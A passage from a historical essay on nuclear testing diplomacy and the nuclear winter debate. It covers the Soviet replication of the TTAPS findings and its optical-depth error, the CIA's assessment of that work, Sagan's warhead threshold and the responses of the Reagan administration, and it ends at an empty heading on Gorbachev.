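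Public interest in nuclear weapons collapsed. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965. Boyer attributes the change partly to better relations with Moscow, enthusiasm for nuclear power, and the fact that weapons tests had become invisible.

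### Why the rivals stopped at an atmospheric ban

The earlier payoff model can show why it took a treaty to move testing underground. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each country's atmospheric tests do 1.5 units of harm to itself and 1.5 to its rival. Testing underground removes this harm, but the country doing it loses 2 units through higher expense and less information.

| Where they test | First country | Second country |
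|---|---|---|
| Both in the air | −3 | −3 |
| First underground, second in the air | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| Both underground | −2 | −2 |

Neither country would move its tests underground alone, because it would gain 1.5 and lose 2. If both move, each is better off by 1. Either could then gain another 0.5 by returning to atmospheric tests, but the other would notice at once. This resembles what happened. Kennedy tested only underground for seven months while the Soviets tested in the atmosphere, then resumed atmospheric tests himself. In June 1963 he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

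In this version, a treaty is worthwhile only if the harm from fallout is more than half the cost of moving tests underground. If fallout harmed neither people's health nor a government's popularity, there would be no reason to sign. But a lower cost of moving could lead to a treaty just as greater fear of fallout could. If the cost had been 4 instead of 2, both countries would have kept testing in the atmosphere. In October 1961 the directors of the American weapons laboratories wanted to continue underground tests partly to improve their techniques in case atmospheric tests were banned. That work may have contributed as much to the treaty as any measurement of fallout in milk.

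Once both countries test only underground, a complete ban would still save each of them 2 units. But that saving is in money and convenience rather than in less fallout in children's bones, so few people demonstrate for it. If being the only country to test is worth 4 units, a country that cheats on a complete ban by testing underground gains 2 after subtracting the added expense and inconvenience, and its rival might never find out.

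### Nuclear testing today

Governments agreed on a treaty against all nuclear explosions, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, only in 1996. It is not in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. India and Pakistan tested underground in 1998, and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017. As of the end of 2025, no other country had carried out a confirmed nuclear explosion this century.

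The restraint has looked less secure recently. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then asked Russian officials for proposals on possible preparations for testing. Neither leader proposed resuming atmospheric tests.

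### Evidence that could settle the question

The American side is fairly well documented. Fallout created the political pressure, officials saw an atmospheric ban as a way to relieve it, and after the inspection talks failed, that ban was the only agreement left to sign. The Soviet side is much less certain, and the most useful new evidence would be records of how Khrushchev and his colleagues discussed the ban between August 1962 and July 1963. If they talked about China, Germany and defence budgets, the interests view would be right about the timing. The findings view would be much stronger if they were shown casualty estimates and argued about the numbers.

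Historians could test the physicists' appeal from Arzamas-16 in the same way. They would need to know when it left the laboratory, who passed it on, and whether its arguments appear in any government paper written before Khrushchev's speech of 2 July. If the appeal reached him in the spring of 1963 and its arguments appeared in his instructions to negotiators, that would be strong evidence for both the findings view and the contacts view. If it stayed in a ministry file, Sakharov's role would be much smaller than his admirers believe.

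The best evidence of how much fallout mattered to Kennedy would come from occasions when he had to choose between reducing it and something else he wanted. He faced such a choice in 1962 and resumed atmospheric testing. A private record showing that he preferred an atmospheric ban to a complete one, even if the Soviets had accepted inspection, would suggest that fallout mattered more to him, but in June 1963 his negotiating position was still to seek a complete ban first.

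## How independent the Soviet confirmation of nuclear winter was

Soviet scientists could check American claims about fallout by measuring their own milk and rain. They could not observe nuclear winter without a nuclear war, but they could run their own calculations, and by August 1983 these showed a severe cooling. Very little of this result was independent, although scientists on both sides called it independent confirmation. The Soviet team ran its own computer program but took its model of the winds, its war scenario and its figures for smoke from the West. The result was some evidence that the cooling would still occur in a model with winds and oceans, but almost none that burning cities would produce as much smoke as the Americans supposed.

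### A Soviet mathematician in Colorado

In 1972, long before anyone worried about smoke from nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on scientific exchange that covered climate research. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Center in Moscow, later travelled to America under these agreements. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment prepared with two other intelligence bodies, outlines his career. In 1976 his superiors moved him from the physics of gases and plasmas to climatology. Two years later they sent him to the United States to study general circulation models and write a version that would run on slower Soviet machines. He went back in 1980 and 1982. During these visits the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado let him use its Cray-1 supercomputer.

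Aleksandrov reported that his simplified model needed 40 hours to simulate one year on the BESM-6, the computer he had in Moscow. He thought a Cray-1 could do the same work in about eight minutes. On the BESM-6, his team could not easily try dozens of smoke estimates to see which ones mattered.

The Computing Center had started modelling the climate in the 1970s to study carbon dioxide and other human influences, so it did not build its model for a propaganda campaign. But it had few climate specialists. In August 1983 Aleksandrov told Goure, the Pentagon-funded analyst, that he had reluctantly become head of the climate laboratory a year earlier. He said his team had some 20 mathematicians and computer scientists "and not a single meteorologist".

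### Four months from Cambridge to Erice

In April 1983 the TTAPS group showed its findings to invited scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Goure names Aleksandrov as the only Soviet scientist there, but the CIA chronology lists Georgiy Golitsyn, an atmospheric physicist. Goure is probably right, since Aleksandrov said later that year that taking part in the meeting had inspired his work.

The following month more than 500 Soviet scientists met in Moscow to discuss the threat of nuclear war. Golitsyn presented the only paper specifically about the climate, and Aleksandrov did not speak. Golitsyn said that estimating the total effect would require numerical models of the atmosphere that did not yet exist anywhere in the world.

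By August, Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov had a result, which Aleksandrov presented at the annual International Seminar on Nuclear War in Erice, Sicily. The Computing Center had already printed the paper in English. The CIA considered this speed highly unusual for Soviet science, where even computer paper was scarce. Its analysts credited Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice president, with finding the resources.

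The haste doesn't prove a political motive, because scientists everywhere hurry to be first and Aleksandrov already had a working model. Stronger evidence is that the Computing Center published the paper only in English in 1983, with an abridged Russian version following in 1984. At Erice, Goure asked Velikhov why Soviet scientists did not provide their own data, and Velikhov replied, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way."

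### What the model added and what it borrowed

TTAPS had modelled a single column of air. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov divided the whole atmosphere into boxes measuring 12 degrees of latitude by 15 degrees of longitude, in two layers reaching up to about 12 kilometres, and let winds carry heat between them. They connected the atmosphere to a simple model of the upper ocean so that the sea's temperature could change, whereas the first American simulations had held it fixed. Theirs was the first three-dimensional test of nuclear winter, and even critics gave them credit for that.

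However, the boxes were very large. At the latitude of Kansas, each covered about 1.7 million square kilometres, so about five would cover the contiguous United States. A model like this could suggest whether the interior of a continent would freeze, but it could not reliably forecast conditions in any particular part of it.

In 1984 the two scientists added moving smoke to their model. Earlier models had treated smoke as a uniform layer that stayed in place. In the new version, winds carried the smoke from its starting position over the Northern Hemisphere. The smoke also absorbed sunlight, which heated the air and changed the winds. The northern Hadley cell, the loop in which air normally rises near the equator and sinks farther north, disappeared in the model, while the southern one grew and helped carry smoke across the equator. By day 99 of the simulation, Central Africa was about 50°C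 colder than normal. Goure (1986) acknowledged in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* that similar American simulations did not yet include moving smoke. But the model started with far too much smoke, and the cooling in Africa depended on that amount.

The team took most of the ingredients from published or circulated Western work:

| Part of the 1983 calculation | Origin |
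|---|---|
| A war of 10,000 megatons | An early TTAPS draft |
| A million square kilometres of burning forest | Crutzen and Birks |
| How opaque the smoke and dust would be | TTAPS, which the Soviet team misread |
| Winds and air temperature | An American two-layer model, in a version that the RAND Corporation documented in 1971 |
| Computer runs | The Computing Center in Moscow |

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov were open about this. Their paper named the American circulation model, and five of its six references were Western. Borrowing the model was less of a problem than borrowing the smoke estimates, because the laws that govern moving air are the same in both countries, but nobody knew how much soot a burning city would put into the sky.

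Suppose that the TTAPS result could be wrong for only two reasons. Cities might produce much less smoke than TTAPS assumed, or winds and oceans might bring in enough heat to prevent a freeze. If each assumption has a 50 percent chance of being right, independently of the other, then the chance that the result holds is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

A three-dimensional model that settled the question of winds and oceans in favour of TTAPS would raise that chance to 0.5. Ten more models using the same smoke estimates would leave it there. Only new evidence about smoke, for instance from large fires, could raise it further. These numbers are invented, but they show why agreement between two teams can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

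### An error in the optical depth

The Soviet calculation also contained a serious mistake. Smoke and dust absorb some sunlight and scatter some, and the scattered light can still reach the ground and warm it. TTAPS had given an optical depth for both effects together, but Aleksandrov and Stenchikov used it as though it measured absorption alone, so in their model pale dust blocked light just as soot does.

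They set the optical depth at 7. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German physicist, P. Carl, corrected it to 2.2. By the formula used earlier for overhead sunlight, this correction raises the share of light that gets through from exp(−7), or about 0.1 percent, to exp(−2.2), or 11 percent.

The CIA analysts expressed the error as an amount of smoke. The Soviet inputs, they wrote, were roughly equivalent to 700 million tons of it, compared with 100 to 300 million in the TTAPS study. Michael MacCracken, a modeller at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, put the equivalent at about 1,000 million tons, according to Goure. The two estimates can differ because the Soviet model specified how opaque the cloud was, and one has to assume how much light a gram of smoke absorbs to turn that into a mass. The lower figure is easy to reproduce. If the 225 million tons in the TTAPS base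 case correspond to the corrected optical depth of 2.2, then an optical depth of 7 corresponds to

225 × 7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 716 million tons

More smoke adds little cooling once a cloud absorbs 95 percent of the sunlight, because there is little left to absorb. In the Soviet model, a 10,000-megaton war (optical depth 7) and a 100-megaton attack on cities (optical depth 3) both cooled the land of the Northern Hemisphere by an average of 15°C at the worst point. Soviet spokesmen could therefore say that almost any nuclear war would bring a nuclear winter, and their model supported the claim.

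The extra smoke mainly made the cold last longer. If a cloud's optical depth halves every 30 days, it takes 84 days to fall from 7 to 1, but only 34 days to fall from 2.2 to 1. In the corrected Soviet runs, the northern land cooled by at most 8 to 10°C on average and returned to normal after 50 to 70 days, rather than about a year. The lower optical depth explains only part of this difference, because Stenchikov and Carl also started much of the smoke lower in the atmosphere and let rain remove more of it.

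### Washington, Moscow and the US Congress

Aleksandrov and Golitsyn both presented papers at the Washington conference where TTAPS announced its findings on 31 October 1983. The next day a satellite television link connected the conference with scientists in Moscow. (The CIA chronology dates the link to 16 November, the day *Pravda* reported on it.) Sagan opened the conversation by saying that a wide range of studies in both countries supported the TTAPS conclusions.

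Soviet scientists differed from TTAPS on several points. Yuri Izrael, who headed the Soviet committee for weather and the environment, estimated that about 1 percent of the fine particles would reach the stratosphere, while TTAPS put 5 percent of the smoke there. He also thought that gases from the fires might cause greenhouse warming after the cold had passed. Kirill Kondratyev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, described a different cause of cooling, nitrogen dioxide from the fireballs. Goure dismissed these differences as trivial because none of them affected the prediction of a nuclear winter. But the Soviet government would probably have left them out if it had scripted the findings to agree perfectly with TTAPS.

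Sagan then asked for information that only the Soviets could provide: the sizes of particles from Soviet nuclear tests before 1963, measurements of smoke from large Soviet fires, and the kinds of war that Soviet scientists considered likely. After a tense pause, Izrael answered that the discussions should continue. The space scientist Roald Sagdeev suggested that joint work might use data from the tests.

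Richard Turco, the lead author of TTAPS, complained in 1984 that the Soviet side had supplied no substantial physical data in the eight months after the conference. Secrecy could explain much of this, since data from weapons tests can reveal details of the weapons, and Goure himself thought that the government kept its studies of possible wars from civilian scientists. The lack of data on forest fires is harder to explain, because the Soviet press had reported such fires in several years of the 1970s.

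On 8 December 1983 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield hosted a Soviet-American scientific forum in Washington. Velikhov said there that exploding 100 megatons could cause a nuclear winter, but he did not mention that the TTAPS scenario divided those megatons among a thousand warheads aimed at city centres. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa gave the threshold as 500 to 1,000 megatons, perhaps because he had mistaken Sagan's estimate of 500 to 2,000 warheads for a figure in megatons. Only four months earlier, Velikhov had written that there were "still many question marks" about the global effects.

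Kapitsa also argued that the findings were credible because different groups had reached similar results. This would have been a good argument if the groups had estimated the smoke separately.

Aleksandrov became the most widely travelled Soviet speaker on nuclear winter and also appeared before a congressional subcommittee. In April 1984 he told a Soviet press agency that a nuclear war of any size would either wipe out humanity or reduce it to a level "lower than prehistoric". No climate model alone could show that, because survival would also depend on how much food people had stored, what they could still grow or trade, and whether governments survived.

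### Golitsyn and Ginzburg's separate model

Golitsyn and Aleksandr Ginzburg, his colleague at the Institute of Atmospheric Physics in Moscow, started instead from their studies of dust storms on Mars, in which dust absorbs sunlight, warms the atmosphere and cools the ground. They applied the same reasoning to Earth with a simple model of two layers, the atmosphere and the surface.

Golitsyn's group took little from Aleksandrov's method, and in May 1983 Golitsyn apparently did not even know that the Computing Center was working on the problem. But his group also took its smoke estimates from Crutzen and Birks, and its work, like the TTAPS study, had grown out of research on Mars. So the Soviet Union had two models with rather different physics, but neither was an independent test of the smoke estimates.

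Golitsyn and Ginzburg later looked at evidence from their own country, the enormous forest and peat fires that burned in Siberia in 1915. Goure cites reports that the smoke covered 6.8 million square kilometres and reduced average August sunlight in Siberia by 35 percent. Crops suffered, but surface temperatures do not seem to have changed appreciably. This looks like evidence against nuclear winter, though the reduction in sunlight was far smaller than TTAPS predicted. In May 1986 Golitsyn and Ginzburg argued that the fires had burned only a tenth of the area previously reported, and accepted that forest smoke differs from the smoke of burning cities. Research of this kind could have made the Soviet contribution more independent, but it came nearly three years after the claim of confirmation.

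### Soviet critics

The agreement reached at Erice in 1983 also provided for a technical exchange between the two countries. Velikhov signed the agreement with Pauling's old opponent Edward Teller, who became a prominent critic of nuclear winter. In August 1984 five Americans, four of them from Livermore, met 27 Soviet scientists at the Computing Center. Nikita Moiseyev, its deputy director, told them that the simulations were essentially right and that it was time to move on to other problems. The organisers had scheduled two Soviet papers on large fires but cancelled both.

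Mikhail Budyko, one of the best-known Soviet climatologists, disagreed with Moiseyev in front of the visitors. He pointed out that small differences in how models represent physical processes can produce very different results. He thought researchers had duplicated each other's work too much and needed independent methods, and he saw promise in evidence from seasonal temperature changes, climate change over the past hundred years, and prehistoric mass extinctions. His objection was close to that of American critics, though he did not claim that a nuclear winter was impossible.

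In Kondratyev's own theory, nuclear explosions cooled the climate mainly through nitrogen dioxide. He attributed 0.3°C of cooling in the Northern Hemisphere to the atmospheric tests of 1958 to 1962, and scaling this up to a 10,000-megaton war gave him about 10°C even without smoke. Western scientists doubted this calculation, which assumes that an effect too small to separate easily from ordinary weather would grow in proportion to the megatons. Kondratyev also noted that pollution rarely rises above the natural clouds, which suggests that clouds remove a good deal of it. According to the CIA, he thought Aleksandrov and like-minded scientists had drawn conclusions far beyond what their limited work justified.

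But Kondratyev was an inconsistent critic. In January 1986 the Soviet news agency TASS quoted him to foreign readers as claiming that no serious researcher still doubted nuclear winter. In the same interview he predicted a "nuclear summer" in the areas hit.

These disagreements are evidence that Soviet science was not completely scripted. Some also reflected rivalry between the state weather service and the Academy, which both wanted to lead the research. At a meeting in Boston in January 1985, American participants heard that Soviet military representatives at one institute wanted to model smaller wars, in case these had only regional effects. The Soviet public heard little of this doubt.

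### The secret American assessment

In an assessment completed in December 1984, the CIA and its partners wrote that Soviet research was "derived almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models", and they called it replication rather than verification. They believed Moscow mainly wanted to influence Western scientists and, through them, the public and politicians. They credited Soviet researchers with two modest contributions, the three-dimensional model and the modeling of smoke as it moved.

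Their most damaging finding was that Soviet scientists had privately admitted conceptual errors that exaggerated the cooling, but kept presenting the results publicly as certain. The released text has gaps where it refers to some of the people involved, so outside readers can't tell who made these admissions or how much they conceded. Stenchikov's correction a year later makes the charge more believable, as does his colleagues' continued use of the old results. Velikhov wrote in January 1986 that temperatures would fall by 30 to 50°C, figures that Goure traced to the 1983 calculation. Moiseyev also kept using the old results, although Stenchikov worked under him.

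The analysts also reported that the Soviet side had not agreed to compare American and Soviet circulation models directly. In such a test, both teams would run their models with the same smoke inputs. Any difference in the results would then come from the models, and agreement could not be due to offsetting errors in the smoke inputs. Soviet scientists had also shown some interest in joint experiments, but higher officials had apparently vetoed them. Refusing such an easy test is stronger evidence of a political purpose than using a borrowed model.

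The assessment makes the gap between American and Soviet temperature results look larger than it was. The analysts wrote that Western studies allowing for the oceans found declines of around 10°C, while the Soviet model found a decline of about 40°C over the United States. But the Soviet figure is for one region, and inland regions cool more than the average. At the coldest point, the Soviet model's average decline for all northern land was 15°C, which was still larger than most Western results.

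### How much to trust the American critics

The agencies behind these criticisms had reason to welcome evidence that the Soviet confirmation was hollow. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence staff of the Department of Energy, which built American nuclear weapons, helped prepare the assessment, and the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for both of Goure's studies. The assessment disclaimed any judgment on whether nuclear winter was real, yet it also said that early American models had "grossly exaggerated" the effects of smoke from cities.

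The assessment and Goure's studies also don't independently confirm each other. Goure thanked MacCracken and another Livermore scientist, Joseph Knox, for helping him obtain Soviet papers and comments on them. Both men had been at the Moscow meeting. The intelligence agencies said most of their information came from the international scientific and diplomatic communities, and those sources may well have included some of the same people.

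According to a footnote in the assessment, a few Western scientists would disagree with it and consider the Soviet research original and independent. One could defend that view, because the Soviet team didn't need new smoke figures to test whether TTAPS had been wrong to leave out winds. In 1985 Goure wrote that Soviet scientists had contributed very little, if anything, but a year later even he credited them with building the first rough three-dimensional model, making an early attempt to simulate the movement of smoke, and allowing the sea's temperature to change.

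However, the main criticism doesn't depend on the Pentagon or the CIA. Turco wanted other scientists to take nuclear winter seriously, but he still called the Soviet study "a very weak piece of work, crude and seriously flawed". Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues in *Foreign Affairs* for organising "independent confirmation", but in a footnote there he described their simulation as very crude. The Soviet paper's references show where its inputs came from, and one of its two authors corrected its largest error.

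The assessment was also secret until 2010, so its authors were not writing it to win over the public, but they could still have been telling their superiors what they wanted to hear. The evidence from Turco, Sagan and Stenchikov is enough to establish the borrowing and the errors without the assessment. Its claims about Soviet motives deserve more caution, particularly since its authors admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed.

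### Aleksandrov's disappearance

On 31 March 1985 Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid. Nobody has publicly established what happened to him. Later that year Velikhov edited a book on nuclear war, *The Night After*, in which Stenchikov devoted more than half of his chapter to the Computing Center's earlier model and results. The book never mentions Aleksandrov. Goure thought the omission was deliberate and connected it with the disappearance. The monograph by Stenchikov and Carl, published in English in East Berlin, did name him.

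Removing Aleksandrov's name would make sense if Soviet officials suspected that he had defected, but it doesn't show that he had. In December 1985 Moiseyev called him "irreplaceable" in a Soviet newspaper and suggested, without offering proof, that unnamed agencies, presumably Western ones, had "removed" him for publicising nuclear winter. The CIA had questioned a defector who knew about Soviet research in this field, but that person can't have been Aleksandrov, because the agency finished its assessment more than three months before he vanished.

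Vladimir Alexandrov's disappearance has no bearing on the physics of nuclear winter, although it has encouraged much speculation about the subject. Stenchikov continued the modelling without him and published less severe results, which anyone could compare with American ones.

### Did the KGB invent nuclear winter?

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, went much further than Goure. He told his biographer, Pete Earley, that the KGB had invented nuclear winter to stop NATO from stationing Pershing II missiles in Europe. In his account, Soviet scientists wrote a false report on how nuclear war would affect the climate, and the KGB spread its contents to peace groups, environmentalists and the journal *Ambio*, where Crutzen and Birks published their estimate.

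The origin of the idea contradicts his claim that the KGB planted it. Crutzen and Birks arrived at the idea about smoke through their own work on smog, and the TTAPS group took it up from them, so neither needed a Soviet report. If the KGB had planted the theory by 1982, it is also strange that Golitsyn told a large Soviet conference in May 1983 that the necessary models did not exist. Aleksandrov then had to assemble a calculation in a few months from American parts, which is strange for the same reason.

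CIA analysts looked for Soviet propaganda about nuclear winter in 1984 and found plenty of it. They still concluded that the ideas and data were American, although American intelligence would have gained a great deal by exposing a forgery. They complained that the Soviets had copied nearly everything, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Soviets had made nuclear winter up.

Tretyakov may have exaggerated the importance of something real. Soviet officials did promote nuclear winter abroad, and the KGB could have helped. But his larger claim rests on his word unless historians find a Soviet document from before 1982 that predicts darkness and cold from the smoke of burning cities, and evidence that it reached *Ambio* or the two chemists.

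### The two joint studies

The largest joint effort was a study by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of an international council of scientific academies and unions. Scientists from both blocs met at its workshops in Stockholm, Leningrad, Paris, Toronto and Essex between November 1983 and June 1985. Western participants went to Leningrad in May 1984 hoping for measurements from Siberian forest fires, but heard Aleksandrov present his model again.

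At the Paris workshop that October, Moiseyev acknowledged that the hardest problem was determining how much soot would be in the atmosphere. He mentioned that scientists had found soot 5 to 6 kilometres above a large Siberian fire that year and that rain had not washed it out. Modellers needed this kind of evidence, but nobody had measured how the smoke absorbed light, and the dimming seemed no greater than usual.

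SCOPE did not accept everything the Soviet participants offered. Yuri Svirezhev of the Computing Center submitted a study of what nuclear war would do to ecosystems and populations. He based his temperatures on the uncorrected 1983 model, and in one version he assumed four times as much burning forest as Crutzen and Birks had. Western scientists criticised the study so heavily that the committee decided it deserved at best minor consideration. The Computing Center published it unchanged, at 267 pages, and Svirezhev handed it out at SCOPE's Washington meeting in September 1985.

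SCOPE's volume on physics and climate, by Pittock and his colleagues, had six main authors, none of them Soviet. The study concluded that the indirect effects of a large nuclear war, especially on climate and food, could do more harm worldwide than the explosions. Soviet scientists therefore joined in a finding that still rested largely on Western evidence. Their participation fell short of independent confirmation, but it was more useful than the earlier mutual praise because scientists from outside the Soviet Union could inspect the Soviet work and reject the weakest of it.

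The United Nations published its own study in 1988 at the General Assembly's request. The Secretary-General appointed a group of experts that included members from both blocs. They reviewed existing research and made no new measurements of smoke. They found the evidence conclusive that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide, and they thought the risk would be greatest if the war destroyed large northern cities in summer.

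Like the UN radiation committee's first report in 1958, the 1988 study gave both sides a text that each knew the other's scientists had accepted. In that sense nuclear winter had become shared evidence, even though nobody in the Soviet Union had independently confirmed the amount of smoke. The radiation committee's report came out five years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the 1988 study came out several months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, so it can't have influenced their decision to sign.

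## Whether nuclear winter findings changed nuclear policy and arsenals

By early 1985 Ronald Reagan was citing nuclear winter in public, and senior Soviet officials had reportedly received briefings on it. The theory gave politicians in both countries new arguments, but there is little evidence that it led either government to cut its arsenal. The best evidence that it did is what Mikhail Gorbachev said after he left office. Records from his years in power point more clearly to missile defence, the economy and his plans for reform as reasons for the cuts.

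### Sagan's threshold

In 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meant for each other's homeland, and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons in all. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan argued that a war in which 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads exploded could cause a climatic catastrophe. He estimated that simpler attacks could do the same with a few hundred explosions over cities, or with 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield explosions at targets such as missile silos. He called the threshold very rough and thought prudent governments should assume it was below 500.

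Sagan concluded that all the nuclear powers together should have fewer warheads than the threshold, which meant a cut of more than 90 percent. Cutting 18,000 by 90 percent leaves 1,800, which is still within his range, and reaching 500 takes a cut of about 97 percent. He wanted arsenals so small that no computer failure, miscalculation or "madness in high office" could cause a nuclear winter. He didn't think this required giving up deterrence, because governments in the 1950s and 1960s had considered about a thousand warheads enough to destroy either superpower.

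The threshold also weakened the case for striking first. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based strategic missiles and the United States about 1,050. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each missile, and more for bomber bases and command posts. Sagan put the total at 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. An attack that large might cross the threshold by itself, and the smoke could then reach the attacker's own country in about ten days.

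Sagan compared several timetables for disarmament. A nuclear freeze would only have stopped the arsenals from growing. Under the version of "Build-Down" that Representative Albert Gore proposed in August 1983, each side would have had 8,500 warheads by 1991 or 1992 and 6,500 by 1997. At that rate the two countries would not have got below the threshold until about 2020, which Sagan thought too slow. "Deep Cuts", based on a proposal by the former diplomat George Kennan, would have halved the arsenals by about 1995 and brought them below the threshold by 2000.

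A count of warheads is a crude measure of the danger. The CIA and its partners objected that the cooling depends on the mass of smoke, and so on how well the targeted cities burn, and that it would worsen gradually rather than set in at a single point. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that Edward Teller's colleagues at Livermore thought Sagan might be overstating the effects by a factor of two or three. If each warhead produced only a third as much smoke as Sagan assumed, it would take 1,500 to 6,000 warheads to cross the threshold. The two countries had far more than that, so there would still be a case for large cuts, though to a higher number.

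Governments might also respond to a threshold in dangerous ways. Sagan acknowledged that a smaller nuclear power might build 500 to 2,000 warheads so that the great powers would take it seriously. A country might move its missiles next to cities so that any attack on the missiles would start enormous fires. He expected governments to reject such ideas because they would make nuclear war more likely or more destructive.

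### Reagan, Weinberger and Congress

In an interview on 11 February 1985, Reagan said that many reputable scientists were warning that nobody would win a nuclear war because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". The documentary producer Retro Report quotes him mentioning nuclear winter by name. In the same interview, he said that the United States was militarily behind the Soviet Union and had fewer warheads than in 1967 (Reagan Library, 1985). Sagan, who counted only strategic warheads, wrote that the United States was ahead and always had been. Both could be right about the numbers, because the total American stockpile had shrunk while its strategic part had grown.

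The interview shows that Reagan knew about the theory almost three years before he signed the INF Treaty, but not that it changed what he wanted. He had announced his missile defence programme, SDI, seven months before the public heard about the TTAPS findings. In November 1981 he had offered to cancel the Pershing II and the new ground-launched cruise missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and similar missiles.

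Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, sent Congress a report on nuclear winter in March 1985. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985) discussed the science and then its implications for deterrence, new weapons, arms reductions, SDI and civil defence. On 2 March, NBC News reported that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid. Representative Timothy Wirth told NBC that the lesson was to "build less".

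Badash argued that the administration took the theory as another reason to keep its deterrent. Sagan thought the size of the arsenals was itself a danger. Sagan and the administration disagreed mainly about whether deterrence could fail, a question outside the scope of climate models.

Sagan argued with Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, at a congressional hearing that month. The Los Angeles Times article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study* quotes Sagan calling SDI a "Maginot Line in the sky", after the French fortifications that German invaders bypassed. He proposed that American and Soviet scientists study nuclear winter together. Perle refused, saying that Soviet scientists tainted their findings with politics. Soviet officials had apparently vetoed joint experiments too, so both governments had turned down research that might have produced evidence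 they both trusted.

The Pentagon paid for studies of what the theory might mean in practice. The Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a 73-page report that the Palomar Corporation wrote for the Defense Nuclear Agency in 1985. The report warned that moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily help them survive in the long run. *Implications of the nuclear winter thesis*, a technical report on work done between May 1984 and June 1985, also considered targeting, new weapons and arms control. In a passage that the Nautilus Institute quotes, it suggested that planners might have to rethink how to limit damage to their own country while still achieving their wartime goals. Such a change would support the findings view, but the technical report described it only as a possibility, and the Palomar report was not official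 policy.

### Missile defence and smaller warheads

Supporters of SDI could argue that a defence would keep warheads away from cities and so prevent the fires. Sagan replied that it would still let too many through. He wrote that optimistic experts expected a defence to miss 5 to 30 percent of the attacking missiles, while most competent estimates were between 50 and 99 percent. If both countries had such a defence and fired everything they had, then

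warheads that get through = warheads fired × share missed

The table applies this to the strategic arsenals of 1983, to the combined START I ceiling of 12,000, and to a much smaller force.

| Warheads fired | 5% missed | 30% missed | 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 900 | 5,400 | 9,000 |
| 12,000 | 600 | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Against the arsenals of 1983, even the best of these defences would let through more than 500 warheads. A defence would have to stop over 97 percent of all warheads to keep the number that got through below the bottom of Sagan's range. With 4,000 warheads, stopping 95 percent would be enough. Missile defence would therefore protect the climate better after deep cuts, but Sagan expected each side to answer the other's defences by building more warheads, which could prevent the cuts. He added that intercepting warheads just above their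 targets could itself start fires if the interceptors carried nuclear charges or the attacker set its warheads to explode when struck.

The theory could also justify smaller and more accurate weapons. Sagan described warheads of one to ten kilotons that would land within about 35 metres of a target and burrow into the ground before exploding. A one-kiloton explosion two or three metres down digs a crater about 60 metres across, enough to destroy a missile silo about 35 metres away. It would produce little fire or soot, so several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter.

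Sagan thought a world with only a small number of these weapons would be safer for the climate. But he called them the "perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", since a country could use them to disarm its rival without bringing a nuclear winter on itself. During the changeover, both sides would also have enough new warheads to tempt them to strike first and enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter. He would have accepted the new warheads only after both countries had reduced their larger warheads below the threshold.

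American planners had been moving towards lower yields for years, because an accurate missile can destroy its target with a smaller explosion. Smaller warheads in the late 1980s would therefore not show that anyone was worried about smoke. The new missiles and SDI present the same problem, because the US government had planned them before it heard of nuclear winter. Only a departure from those plans would show that the theory had an effect.

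### The American forecast for Soviet forces

In December 1984 the CIA and its partners forecast that Soviet nuclear weapons policy would not change "solely as a result of Nuclear Winter research". Their reasons were that the scientific evidence was not yet convincing and, more important in their view, that Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own weapons programmes because of the theory.

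Soviet leaders had at least heard of the theory. Velikhov claimed to have briefed the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and Nikolai Ogarkov, until recently chief of the General Staff. The analysts believed such briefings had taken place but saw no significant military interest in the theory.

They also explained why Soviet generals might resist the theory. Soviet plans emphasised a massive first strike, which would be suicidal if the theory was right. Prevailing winds would carry smoke from Europe and America to the Soviet Union faster than Soviet smoke could reach America, so the Soviet Union might suffer somewhat more. The analysts expected officials with so much to lose to demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet.

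The analysts listed a few signs that would suggest Soviet leaders took the theory seriously. Civil defence planners might stockpile food for about a year instead of 30 days, and targeting staff might start to consider how easily a target would burn. But belief in nuclear winter would not necessarily have made the world safer, because leaders who decided that they could never use nuclear weapons might have put more effort into conventional forces or biological weapons.

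The analysts expected Moscow to keep opposing large reductions in its medium and heavy intercontinental missiles, but less than two years later Gorbachev offered to halve them. This doesn't prove that they were wrong about nuclear winter, because they had said only that the research would not produce such a change by itself, and the Soviet Union had changed leaders in the meantime.

### Gorbachev's recollections

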